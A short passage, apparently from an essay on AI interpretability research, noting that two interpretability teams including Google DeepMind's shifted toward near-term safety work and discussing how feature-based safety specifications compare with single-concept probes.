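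The team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. A specification such as "no harmful feature is active" requires a nearly complete list of a model's features, and two of the groups best placed to produce one have turned to other work. Specifications that use a probe for a single concept depend less on such a list.
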